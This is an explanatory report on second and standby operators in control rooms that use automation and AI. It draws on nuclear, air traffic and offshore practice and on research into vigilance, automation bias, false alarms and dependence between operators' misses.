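# Second and standby operators in control rooms that use automation and AI

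## What operators and automation each do in a control room

A control room is where a few people run something too large, too fast or too dangerous to work by hand, such as a nuclear reactor, a power grid, a chemical plant or the traffic around an airport. In many control rooms, a machine runs the process from moment to moment while a person watches it, sets its goals and steps in when needed, which engineers call supervisory control. The person will sometimes look away or misread a display, so companies and regulators often put more people on a safety task than it needs, hoping that one will catch what another misses. This is called human redundancy.

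Whether an extra operator makes the operation safer depends on the process, what the automation does, and the extra operator's job. An extra operator helps only by noticing something the first one missed while there is still time to correct it. Adding one brings talk and distraction, creates another post to fill overnight, and sometimes puts another person within range of an explosion. Two operators can also each assume that the other is watching.

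### Two rooms

The 2013 revision of the *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses to train inspectors, describes a typical nuclear plant crew. Two licensed reactor operators work the main panels. One, the operator at the controls, watches the panels, makes small adjustments to power, water level and pressure, and may not leave until a colleague takes over. The other, the balance-of-plant operator, runs routine tests, follows up alarms and handles other work that would distract the operator at the controls. A unit supervisor with a senior licence directs them both. Except in an emergency, the supervisor must approve any change in reactor power. The shift manager is responsible for the whole plant and declares any emergency. Unlicensed operators make rounds of the plant and operate equipment outside the control room.

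The crew also includes a shift technical advisor, who need not touch the controls. The NRC created this post after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island so that every shift would have someone who understood reactor physics and thermodynamics. When something goes wrong, the advisor gives the crew an independent assessment.

In an airport tower, the local controller is responsible for the runways and the airspace around them, and the ground controller is responsible for aircraft and vehicles moving on the ground, according to AVweb's *Who's Who In The Tower*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, lists the duties of each post in *Section 10. Team Position Responsibilities*. Both controllers' first duty is to ensure separation, which means keeping aircraft a safe distance apart. They talk to pilots, scan the scene and the radar display, and record every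 instruction they give. Either may have an associate, who handles phone calls with other controllers and must also ensure separation. A coordinator arranges traffic with other facilities, a flight data controller handles flight plans and weather reports, and a clearance delivery controller reads pilots their clearances and checks that the pilots repeat them correctly.

Few towers need all these people all the time, and in quiet periods one person may work two posts at once. The FAA reminds its controllers that the list of tasks stays the same when fewer people are on duty, so each person has more of them.

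In a reactor control room, machines hold the process steady and the crew supervises them. In an air traffic control tower, pilots fly the aircraft and the controllers themselves keep the aircraft apart, directing them by voice and using software to display positions and carry flight data. Towers therefore provide more evidence about how people back each other up than about how they catch faults in automation.

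### Four ways to share the work

At the lowest level of automation, a machine detects an abnormal reading and raises an alarm, and the crew does everything else. A reactor control room has hundreds of annunciators, which are labelled tiles. When a measurement passes a set value, its tile flashes and a horn sounds. Under the procedures in the NRC manual, the operator who responds to an unexpected alarm silences the horn, reports the alarm to the unit supervisor and takes any action that cannot wait. The operator then checks that no other alarm has come in at the same moment, acknowledges the tile and turns to the written procedure for that alarm, which includes checking other instruments to establish whether the alarm is genuine.

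A machine can also give advice. In the US centres that handle aircraft between airports, a radar associate sits beside the radar controller and uses a decision-support program to plan and speed up the flow of traffic. The controllers issue every instruction themselves.

Some automation acts without waiting for approval unless an operator vetoes it. For example, the automatic control that holds the water level in a reactor vessel makes adjustments all day. Operators can take manual control, and plants expect them to do so without waiting for permission if the automation fails and time is short.

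Finally, a machine can act alone. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) give the example of balancing load on a power grid within milliseconds, where a person is too slow to take part. They accept full automation there, provided engineers have built safety limits and fallbacks into the system.

In practice, these arrangements differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator ignores an alarm or advice, no action follows and the process keeps drifting, but if the operator fails to veto an automated action, it goes ahead whether or not it is right. Sharma and Pursiainen consider this difference crucial. They distinguish AI that a person can interrupt from AI that cannot proceed without a person's approval. They would require approval for high-consequence decisions, such as restoring service after an outage,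 but during steady running they would require only a supervisor who can override the AI. A second operator therefore has to take an action the first operator missed when the automation only alarms or advises, and stop a wrong action when the automation acts unless vetoed.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide the supervisor's job differently, into handovers and error detection. In a handover, a person takes over because the AI has failed or reached its limits. In error detection, the AI keeps running, and the person has to recognise that its output is wrong and decide whether to override it. They rank error detection as more demanding. In both cases, the person needs enough understanding to see that action is necessary and enough control to take it. An overseer who has the responsibility but not that control provides only an illusion of safety. The framework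 is based on earlier research, much of it on conventional automation, rather than on a new experiment.

### The protection system

A reactor's protection system backs up the operators and the normal controls by shutting the process down automatically when a measurement passes a limit. Engineers keep it separate from the normal controls because a fault in those controls can push the process past the limit. If both relied on the same sensor or computer, one failure could cause the emergency and disable the response to it. Engineers also keep the protection system separate from the operators because a crew that has misunderstood the plant's condition may see no need to shut it down.

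Operators and automation back each other up. Under the NRC manual, operators trip the reactor by hand whenever its safety is in jeopardy, and start safeguards that failed to start automatically. The same principle applies to AI. A 2024 technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, which Sharma and Pursiainen cite, covers the use of non-AI safety functions for equipment that AI controls.

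A protection system acts only at preset limits, though, and leaves people to handle anything short of them. The NRC manual has a separate process for degraded conditions that have not yet reached any threshold for action, in which operators and engineers together decide what to watch and when to step in. Some control rooms have no protection system at all. An air traffic control tower, for example, has no switch that can halt two converging aircraft. An extra person is therefore worth more in a tower, where a fault the crew misses can kill people, than in a control room with a working protection system, where it may cause only an unplanned shutdown.

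### Four kinds of extra person

A second operator is on duty at the same time as the first and watches the same system. The tower associate nearly fits this description because the associate and the controller share the duty to ensure separation, and the associate must tell the controller at once about any action taken. The balance-of-plant operator in a reactor control room is a less clear case. This operator sits near the same panels, but mostly to take other work off the operator at the controls. For much of a shift, the two divide the work, and the balance-of-plant operator only incidentally watches the same system.

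A checker repeats a task that someone else has finished. Nuclear plants call this independent verification. A second qualified operator confirms the position of a valve or the result of a calculation, separately from the person who did the work, and signs for it. Checking afterwards doesn't help if the mistake cannot be undone, so when an error would trip the reactor, the second operator confirms each step as the first performs it. Most US utilities also want a colleague to agree before an operator moves almost any control, if they have enough staff. Under the NRC manual's standard, a proper check of this kind covers whether the performer is on the right step of the procedure, what response to expect, and what to do if it does not come.

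A supervisor watches the team and can notice lapses by the crew that no gauge displays. In a small incident on 22 April 1994, with the H. B. Robinson nuclear plant at full power, all the licensed operators left the area at the controls for five to ten seconds. The shift technical advisor, who held no operator's licence, saw the last of them leave and told him that he had to stay, and he came straight back. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) records the episode among several breaches of the agency's staffing rule.

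A standby operator does not keep watch but is ready to take over or help. The shift technical advisor can also be a standby operator. According to NRC training slides, the advisor is within ten minutes of the control room while the reactor is at power, but not necessarily inside it. An advisor who comes from elsewhere brings expertise but has not seen how the trouble began, and has to catch up on arrival. At Robinson, the advisor was well placed to notice that nobody was at the controls, and could not have noticed this from an office down the corridor.

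### Where AI stood in 2025 and 2026

In the cases that US nuclear companies and their suppliers made public in these two years, AI gave advice and people kept control of the plant. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon and three industry bodies made an assistant called NIVA available to US plants. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that NIVA uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions, and that a companion assistant covers operating experience. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported that Constellation, which owns the country's largest nuclear fleet, was already using NIVA. Constellation and Southern Nuclear worked with Blue Wave AI Labs on another advisory program, which forecasts thermal limits (limits on how much power the fuel may produce) in boiling water reactors.

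*AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) describes AI agents that Southern Nuclear's employees have built for maintenance, operations and the review of plant performance. Equipment AI, which Nuclearn (2026) launched in July, is the closest of these products to the alarm tiles. It combines sensor readings with work orders, operator logs and procedures to help staff diagnose an alarm. Nuclearn says in its sales announcement that the tool is live at several plants and has brought "significant improvements" in response time, but gives no figure. The company markets the tool more to engineers than to the operator at the controls.

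Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 2026) reports a test of AI control on PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University. The researchers first adjusted the reactor's power remotely with a conventional digital control loop. They then gave the loop more autonomy with a reinforcement learning model, a program that learns by trial and reward. The reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout, so the AI did the job of the normal controls and was separate from the protection system.

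The NRC wrote in November 2026 that the nuclear sector was "increasingly" exploring AI. A review that it published in 2024 covered its regulations and more than 500 guides and found them generally sufficient for AI. According to Nuclear Engineering International's summary, Southwest Research Institute found potential gaps in 71 guides, many because they imply that a person will do a test or take an action. The analysis also left open whether operators should still train on controls that an AI system works, and whether such a system needs a switch for handing control back. Most of the regulations require only that an action is completed, whether by a person or a machine.

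In the FAA's list of air traffic duties, a person makes every separation decision, and software appears only as a tool for displays, planning, flight data and handoffs. For power grids, the scheme in Sharma and Pursiainen is a proposal for where AI should advise or act, not a description of current practice.

Offshore oil and gas has gone further in moving the control room. Aker BP, a Norwegian oil company, plans to run the Yggdrasil field in the North Sea from Stavanger when production begins in 2027, with two of its three platforms normally unmanned. In Aker BP's *Demonstrated the Future of Oil and Gas Operations*, its operations director for the field says that the crew on shore can start the processing facility, run it and bring it to a safe state without manual work offshore. AI agents will be used in maintenance and planning from the first day, and a high degree of autonomy is a long-term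 ambition. Gerhard Koch, an executive at the supplier Siemens Energy, writes in POWER that the AI will supply anomaly alerts, ranked lists of actions and shift plans. Operators will keep final authority because, he says, a program that gives a slightly different answer each time may be fine for drafting a report but is a risk in a process plant. AI at Yggdrasil will therefore advise at first. Aker BP has also tested a robot on another of its platforms. Aker Solutions reports that operators in Stavanger steered it and scheduled inspection rounds, which it made autonomously, taking pictures, temperatures and gas readings, but it did not operate the process.

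The Norwegian regulator, Havtil, audited the project from 26 to 29 May. Among other things, it examined whether the emergency shutdown system could bring the platforms to a safe state if the link to shore failed, and how more automation would affect the operators' grasp of the situation. It found four breaches of its requirements (Havtil, 2026). They concerned the emergency disconnect function, the way Aker BP qualifies its automated sequences (programs that run equipment without a person carrying out each step), the use of analysis as a basis for decisions, and employees' part in digitalisation projects. Havtil gave the company until 31 August 2026 to explain how it would address the breaches.

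## How one operator catches a fault in the automation, and why faults are missed

Havtil asked how well the operators at Yggdrasil would grasp the situation. The answer depends largely on time, because a fault in the automation usually causes harm after a delay, and the operator has to get through several steps before the harm occurs.

### One fault, minute by minute

When something goes wrong in a nuclear plant, the crew has to notice it, work out the cause, choose a response and carry it out. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, take these stages from ATHEANA, the NRC's method for analysing human error, and list the mistakes typical of each. An operator may miss an important alarm among many others or misjudge a reading from a faulty sensor. Later, the operator may mistake the cause, respond late after misjudging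 how much time is left, skip a step in the procedure or work the wrong control.

The process then adds a delay of its own, because a valve takes time to close. The operator corrects the fault only if

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to choose + time to act + time for the action to take effect < time available

where the time available runs from the start of the fault to the moment when nobody can correct it any more.

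An operator may have little time to catch a fault. Suppose an automatic controller fails and leaves open the valve that fills a tank. The tank is 60% full, its level rises by 1.5 percentage points a minute, and it overflows at 90%, so the operator has 20 minutes to act. A high-level alarm sounds at 75%, ten minutes after the fault began.

| Minutes spent | Operator waits for the alarm | Operator spots the rising trend | Operator waits for the alarm, then blames the gauge |
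|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Diagnosing | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Choosing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Acting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Taking effect | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 19 | 12 | 24 |
| Left over from 20 | 1 | 8 | 4 too late |

An operator who waits for the alarm finishes with only a minute to spare, even without making a mistake, because half the available time has passed before it sounds. If the operator spends five minutes suspecting the gauge, the tank overflows. If a protection system stops the feed pump at 90%, the same error causes a shutdown but no spill.

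Cho and Lee have designed an AI display for reactor operators that would shorten the early steps. It flags a departure from normal behaviour before any alarm sounds, lists several possible diagnoses with a confidence level and reasons for each, and estimates the time left before the reactor shuts down automatically. Their paper describes the design but reports no trial with operators. They warn that AI diagnosis can be unpredictable on events outside its training data, that a faulty instrument can disrupt it, and that it may do worse on a real plant than on the simulator it learned from.

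In an airport tower, noticing a problem can take up most of the response time. Crutchfield, Kang and colleagues (2021, *ISAP 2021 Proceedings*) measured how long noticing took for retired controllers who teach at the FAA's academy and had an average of 26 years of tower experience. Each wore eye-tracking glasses while working the local control post in a simulator, in busy daytime traffic and good visibility. The researchers scripted six abnormal events, including a smoking engine, a vehicle straying near the runway and an aircraft trying to land on the wrong runway. The average time to notice ranged from 14 to 204 seconds, depending on the event. An aircraft approaching at 140 knots covers about half a nautical mile in 14 seconds and nearly eight in 204.

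The researchers timed detection up to the controller's last look at the target before speaking, so an earlier glance that prompted no response did not count as noticing. Among the 12 instructors with usable data, they found no reliable difference between the six quickest and the six slowest in where they looked or how often. The sample may have been too small to show a difference, or the instructors too uniformly expert. The scenarios included no failing automation, so they apply to supervisory control only as a measure of how long very experienced people can take to notice something unexpected while they are busy.

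### Two hours at the screen

People get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, measured it at the FAA's medical institute with 40 university students who had no air traffic training. Each student watched a mock radar screen with 16 aircraft on two flight paths for two hours. Sometimes three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, which was easy to see. At other times two aircraft on the same path reached the same altitude, which a student could find only by comparing numbers. Nine events of either kind occurred every half hour, and each lasted 90 seconds.

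The students found every X, and were as fast at the end as at the beginning. But those working without help took an average of 19.8 seconds to find an altitude match in the first hour and 30.4 seconds in the second. Thackray and Touchstone concluded that long watching mainly harms the detection of things that take some thinking to see. If they are right, a long shift should do less harm to an operator's detection of a flashing alarm tile than of a slow drift that shows only when someone compares two gauges.

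Half the students had a computer aid that announced altitude matches. The researchers had programmed it to miss two real conflicts per student, one in the first half hour and one in the last quarter of an hour. Students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 conflicts it missed (87.5%), and students without it caught 36 of the same 40 (90%). Every miss in both groups came in the last half hour, after 90 minutes of watching. Nobody missed the early conflict, but five of 20 aided students (25%) and four of 20 unaided students (20%) missed the late one. None of these conflicts fell in the middle of the session, so the comparison doesn't show when the decline began.

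Thackray and Touchstone had expected the aid to make students lazy, but the miss rate did not show this. The aid did slow them at the beginning, when aided students took 28.2 seconds to find the conflict that the computer had missed and unaided students took 14.1. The researchers suggest that their instructions may explain the good catch rate, because they had told the aided students that backing up the computer was an important part of the job. They left it to long field studies to find out whether people would stay as alert for months beside an aid that almost never fails.

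In the newest experiment, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 Australian students controlled simulated air traffic through three half-hour scenarios. Conventional automation helped them with 30 conflicts and failed on six. Every three minutes the students rated their fatigue and workload from 1 to 10. For each point that a student's fatigue rose above their own average, they were 1.40 times less likely to catch a conflict that the automation had missed. For each extra point of workload, they were 1.75 times less likely to catch one.

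An earlier study by the same team, with a nearly identical task, found no effect of workload, but generally fresh students responded faster when slightly tired. The later experiment did not reproduce this. A tired or overloaded operator probably catches fewer faults, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and both studies tested students for an afternoon.

### Accepting the machine's answer

An alert operator can still accept a wrong answer from the automation. Mosier and Skitka (1996) described automation bias, the tendency to accept an automatic or AI system's output without checking it enough. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch studied this bias in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), using a task built to resemble control room work. A simulated life-support system for a space capsule runs automatically until a fault occurs. An automated aid then names the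 fault and suggests a repair. The relevant readings stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, and then appear for ten seconds, so the researchers can tell who checked. Two to four readings are enough to confirm or reject most diagnoses.

In earlier studies with this task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. People who checked everything rarely made the error, and people who had never seen the aid fail in training made it more often. Training operators on examples of failure is therefore an inexpensive precaution, but it works only if the trainers can produce convincing failures.

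In their first experiment, with 56 engineering students, Manzey and colleagues then varied how much the aid did. One version only named the fault, another also listed the actions to take, and a third carried them out once the participant agreed. All three improved performance and lowered workload compared with working by hand, and automation bias appeared to a similar degree with each. In their second experiment, on how trust builds up, one failure of the aid changed people's behaviour more than a run of successes did.

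It also distinguished three kinds of error. Some people did not check every reading, some saw a reading that contradicted the aid but discounted it, and some opened the right reading without taking it in. Requiring operators to open the readings before accepting a diagnosis would help only the first group. Someone else who has read the pressure and asks the operator what it is might help the other two.

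Trained people also follow faulty automation. In a 2001 experiment that Manzey and colleagues describe, pilots in simulated icing conditions had one of two aids. One identified where the ice was, and the other also recommended a response. Pilots did better with either aid than with none when it was right, and worse when it was wrong, although they could feel that the aircraft's motion did not fit the advice. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid also recommended a response. This seems to conflict with Manzey's finding that the aid's role made no difference. The difficulty of checking may partly explain the discrepancy, since a pilot in ice has little time for it.

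Later experiments have replaced the conventional aid with AI, or with something that participants believe is AI. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), participants classified images by whether dark or light cells predominated. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on images with 60% dark cells. People got 4% of these images wrong without the AI and 35% wrong with it. A warning that the AI could err lowered this only to 32%. After the AI was removed, people who had used it without the warning still got 24% of such images wrong, compared with 15% for people who had received the warning and 6% for people who had never used the AI. The warning therefore reduced errors more after the AI was removed than while it was giving advice. Classifying cells is very different from running a plant, but the errors are hard to attribute to the task being too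 difficult to check.

### Losing track of the process

An operator can also be out of the loop, having lost track of what the automated process is doing and why. Endsley and Kiris described the problem in 1995 as a loss of both awareness of the situation and the skill to do the job by hand. It mostly slows diagnosis and the choice of response, since the operator has to reconstruct recent events before acting.

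In *Active Participation in Highly Automated Systems*, Idaszak and Hulin (1989) tested a way to help operators catch faults. Their 112 participants worked in pairs, first monitoring a simulated process plant and then diagnosing a failure in it. The researchers told some pairs to learn how the system behaved so that they could prevent deviations and improve its efficiency, and told others that an alarm would sound when a variable needed adjusting. The first group monitored the plant and diagnosed the failure better, and reported less boredom while monitoring and less stress during the diagnosis. Everyone used the same automation, so these differences came from the instructions.

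Griffiths and colleagues changed the automation instead. For half their students, it resolved conflicts by itself, ordering one aircraft to climb. For the other half, it highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same height and left the student to judge whether they would conflict. When the automation failed, students whose system normally resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to step in. They caught about as many failures as the others and raised fewer false alarms. A 12-second delay matters far more when two aircraft are closing on each other than it would for the tank in the example above.

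The result fits a pattern that Onnasch and colleagues found by pooling earlier experiments. As automation does more, people perform routine work better and with less effort, but they do worse when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. A 2002 experiment on the life-support task was an exception. People recovered better with an aid that acted unless they vetoed it than with one that only advised, apparently because they used the veto period to check the diagnosis. However, differences in time pressure between the groups and the effects of practice make that result hard to interpret. In Manzey's first experiment, people had trouble returning to manual work only with the most automated aid.

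Keeping the operator busier with the process should therefore speed up recovery when automation fails. The evidence that it also stops people from accepting a wrong diagnosis is weaker. All of these experiments used conventional automation. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026), a newer experiment, has people control simulated en-route air traffic for eight minutes with highly automated control, then eight with roughly today's tools, then eight while the advanced automation malfunctions. With more than fifteen aircraft on screen and up to three conflicts at once, it is a demanding test of sudden failure, but its 24 minutes are too short for anyone to lose track of the situation as a bored operator does late in a shift.

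### Why most alarms can be false

Operators also miss faults because they have learned to distrust the warnings. Much of this distrust is reasonable, and simple arithmetic explains why.

Suppose a monitoring program judges a process over and over, and one judgement in 10,000 concerns a real fault. The program is wrong 1% of the time, so it misses one real fault in 100 and gives a false warning in one healthy case in 100. In a million judgements there are 100 real faults, and the program catches 99 of them. There are also 999,900 healthy cases, and 1% of those produce 9,999 false warnings. The operator receives 10,098 warnings, of which 99 are real, which is slightly under 1%. In symbols:

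0.0001 × 0.99 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

An operator who dismissed every warning would be right 99 times out of 100 but would miss every fault. If a proper check takes two minutes, checking every warning takes about 337 hours, or 3.4 hours for each fault found.

Engineers can make the program less sensitive. In a million cases that include 100 faults, if this cuts false warnings tenfold, to one healthy case in 1,000, and the program catches 90 faults instead of 99, about 8% of its warnings are real and it misses ten faults. Engineers can also require two independent signs of trouble before a warning sounds. If each sign is wrong 1% of the time, there are about 100 false warnings and 98 real ones, so about half the warnings are real. This only works if the signs are independent, and two programs that read the same faulty sensor are not.

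The same calculation applies whether the warning comes from a fixed limit or from an AI that looks for anomalies, such as the alerts planned for Yggdrasil. An AI can lower the error rate, but real faults are so rare that even a very accurate AI may produce mostly false warnings.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites research suggesting that an aid can be worse than none once its reliability falls below roughly 70% to 75%. Reliability in such figures usually means the share of all judgements that are correct, so the program in the example, at 99%, would be well above that threshold even though nearly every warning it gave was false. The share of warnings that turn out to be real is more useful to an operator, and it can't be worked out from the supplier's advertised accuracy alone. The paper also reports that people tend to expect automation to be perfect and often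 underestimate its reliability once it has made mistakes.

Sounding a warning for longer may not stop operators from missing it. *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware* (Li, Li and Lyu, 2025) used eye tracking to classify how controllers failed to detect warnings. Continuous warnings weakened controllers' awareness of the warnings themselves but improved their sense of what would happen next. A warning can also reach someone and have no effect, as the conflict alert in the Washington tower did before the 2025 midair collision.

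### Trained operators and AI advice

Evidence from working operators who use AI in a realistic simulator is scarce, and most of it concerns whether the AI works. In *Human Machine Performance Envelope*, Bonelli (2026) describes a trial in Madrid in March 2025 to validate an AI assistant for air traffic control. Four controllers handled realistic simulated traffic, with people playing the pilots over the radio. The assistant could take over certain tasks or certain flights, and a yellow circle marked the aircraft it was handling. Unmanned Airspace reports another trial at ENAC, a French aviation university, where eight licensed controllers with over ten years' experience each worked simulated traffic for three days. They used a conventional tool for detecting conflicts, both on its own and with AI advice on how to resolve them. The developers had trained the AI on real controllers' decisions.

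In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), human instructors assess AI agents on a certified training simulator, much as they would assess trainees. This is a sensible way to find out whether an AI can control traffic, but it does not show whether a controller watching the AI would catch its mistakes.

Nuclear research is at an earlier stage. *AutoGraph* (2025) tested operators under time pressure on a full-scope simulator of a Chinese reactor, but they were six graduate students in nuclear science. They used a verification card, common in nuclear plants, that makes the operator confirm each action in two steps. *NuHF Claw* (2026), an AI assistant that guides operators through procedures, has probabilistic checks meant to block unsafe recommendations. Its developers list long simulator trials with active control room crews as future work. In *AI and Operational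 Boundaries* (2026), Andreas Bye of the Halden project, an international nuclear research programme in Norway, recalls that nobody mentioned AI and nuclear power together three years earlier, which helps to explain why the research is less advanced. He also thinks safety claims could rest on traditional systems running in parallel with the AI, so that safety would not depend on the operator spotting bad advice.

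According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), GridOptions is one of the first AI decision-support tools deployed in grid control rooms, where such support is still in its infancy. It offers operators several plans for relieving an overloaded line and leaves the choice entirely to them. In chemical processing, *Managing the unexpected* (2025) reports a simulation of a formaldehyde plant with 92 participants in four groups of 23. The baseline group had no alarm rationalisation, which means removing and ranking alarms so that those left call for action. The best-supported group had an AI decision aid. Most participants were chemical engineering students, with an average age of 25.

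There is very little public evidence on what licensed reactor operators, grid dispatchers or controllers do when AI advice is wrong. The closest evidence on trained professionals comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

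Experience helped, but the experts still got more than half of these cases wrong. Unlike a mammogram, a plant also keeps changing while the operator assesses it. The review cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated and erred so often. A control room AI would presumably be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. There would then be fewer errors in total, but operators might respond worse to each one, since people on the life-support task were most easily misled when they had never seen the aid fail.

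Engineers at Ohio State University tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses on remote patient monitoring, which is closer to supervisory control. Participants judged how likely each patient was to need urgent care. The university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. Inaccurate predictions led to bad decisions, even when the patient data displayed beside them did not support the prediction. The engineers argue that evaluators should test people with good, mediocre and poor versions of such a tool. Few public tests of control room AI have done this.

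### An operator at four in the morning

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a theory by Sterz and colleagues in which oversight is effective if and only if the overseer has the power to intervene (causal power), enough information to recognise the risk (epistemic access), control over their own conduct (self-control) and the intention to do the job properly (fitting intentions). An operator alone with an AI-controlled process at four in the morning is a good case for testing these conditions.

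The power to intervene is the easiest condition to meet. The operator can switch the controller to manual and close the valve. But the operator lacks this power from the start of the shift if the AI works through equipment they cannot override, or if an override requires calling someone who is asleep.

Having all the readings available may be of little help when operators have to go and look for them, as the life-support experiments show. According to Cho and Lee, current control rooms mostly supply alarms and raw data and leave the operator to fit them together. Gaube and colleagues point out that an AI's performance can also change over time, so what an operator learned in training about its weak spots may be out of date.

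Night operators are most likely to fall short on self-control, and Faas and colleagues use fatigue as their example of losing it. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) tested trained military operators who searched for undersea threats with automatic cues after about 24 hours awake. Fatigue affected their performance and their judgement of their own performance differently, so tired operators may misjudge how well they are coping. The operators did not search without the cues while tired, so the experiment cannot isolate how much the cues helped or hurt them. Being awake for 24 hours is also worse than most night shifts.

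The operator surely intends to keep the plant safe, but whether that intention lasts through a quiet night depends partly on the work. Faas and colleagues gave groups of three people 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Good intentions are also a limited safeguard. Thackray and Touchstone's students rated the effort the task needed about the same after two hours as at the start, but their boredom roughly doubled on a nine-point scale and their detection slowed by half.

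The theory treats each condition as either met or not met, but fatigue builds gradually, and an operator who meets every condition at midnight may not at 4 a.m. The theory also has no separate condition for time, unless having the power to intervene includes having it soon enough. An alert, motivated operator who can see every reading and close the valve will still be too late to save the tank if the alarm comes at minute 16, because diagnosing the fault, choosing a response and closing the valve take another nine minutes.

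## What a second operator watching the same system adds

A second operator could save that tank by noticing the rising trend before the alarm sounds. One who has read the flow through the valve can also object when the first operator blames the gauge. But two operators do no better than one if both wait for the alarm or both distrust the gauge. A second operator helps less the more often both miss the same fault.

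### How often both miss it

Suppose two operators, each working alone, would miss one fault in ten. If their misses are independent, meaning that one operator's miss makes the other's no more likely, the chance that both miss a fault is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Adding the second operator then cuts missed faults from ten in 100 to one in 100. Engineers use the same arithmetic for backup pumps, and it works when the pumps share no power supply or maintenance crew. Two operators in one control room share a great deal, so their misses may not be independent.

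Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, call full independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual". They think it also unlikely that a checker will miss everything the worker missed, and they expect most pairs to fall in between. Their handbook, which they wrote for the NRC, sets out five levels of dependence, meaning the degree to which one person's miss makes the other's more likely. Each level has a formula for the chance that the second person misses a fault once the first has missed it. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reduce the five formulas to one:

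second person's miss probability = a + (1 − a) × p

Here p is the probability that the second operator would miss the fault if the two operators were independent, and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. One way to read the formula is that in a fraction a of cases, whatever made the first operator miss the fault also makes the second miss it. In the rest, the second operator misses it with probability p.

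| Dependence | a | Second person's miss probability | Its value when p = 0.1 | Chance that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | p | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19p) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 0.015 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6p) ÷ 7 | 0.229 | 0.023 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + p) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

At high dependence the second operator's miss probability never falls below one half, so a second operator can at best halve the number of missed faults. A second operator can cut missed faults by at most a factor of seven at moderate dependence and 20 at low dependence. Dependence therefore matters more when the operators are good. If each misses one fault in 100, two independent operators both miss one in 10,000. Low dependence raises that to six in 10,000 and high dependence to about 50.

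The values of *a* come from judgement. Swain and Guttmann first tried spacing the levels of dependence evenly, at about a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way to certain failure. They dropped that scheme because the jump from zero to low dependence looked much too large, and chose the present values because they gave believable answers. They told analysts to use real data wherever it existed, and to pick the higher level when in doubt. According to Yang and Park, nobody documented a technical basis for the numbers, and analysts have applied them unchanged for more than four decades.

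Yang and Park made a first attempt to measure *a*, using student operators who started up a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of successive actions run from 20% to 100%, a much wider spread than any single level would allow. However, each estimate rests on only one or two double failures in 12 to 16 trials, and the same student performed both actions in each pair, so the study doesn't directly measure dependence between two people. In *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, another 2026 conference paper, Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh still describe dependence among human actions as a critical source of uncertainty in this kind of analysis. The formulas are useful for comparing staffing arrangements, but they can't give a trustworthy miss rate for a particular crew.

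### What makes two people miss the same fault

Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to assume more dependence between people of similar status, training and responsibility, and between tasks close together in space or time. They give the example of someone checking their own tax return. A person who adds a column of figures from the top twice will probably repeat a slip, and one who adds it from the bottom the second time will catch more slips. But either may misread a handwritten 3 as an 8 both times. Waiting a day before checking removes most of the dependence in the arithmetic but does little about an ambiguous instruction, which people tend to read the same way each time.

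A misleading display causes both operators the same difficulty. A second operator is good protection against a lapse of attention, but much weaker protection against a faulty sensor that feeds both screens or a wrong expectation that both operators picked up in training. Yang and Park's preliminary figures fit this explanation. Dependence between two actions was about 26 percentage points lower when the actions used different parts of the display, although the figures come from one person at a time.

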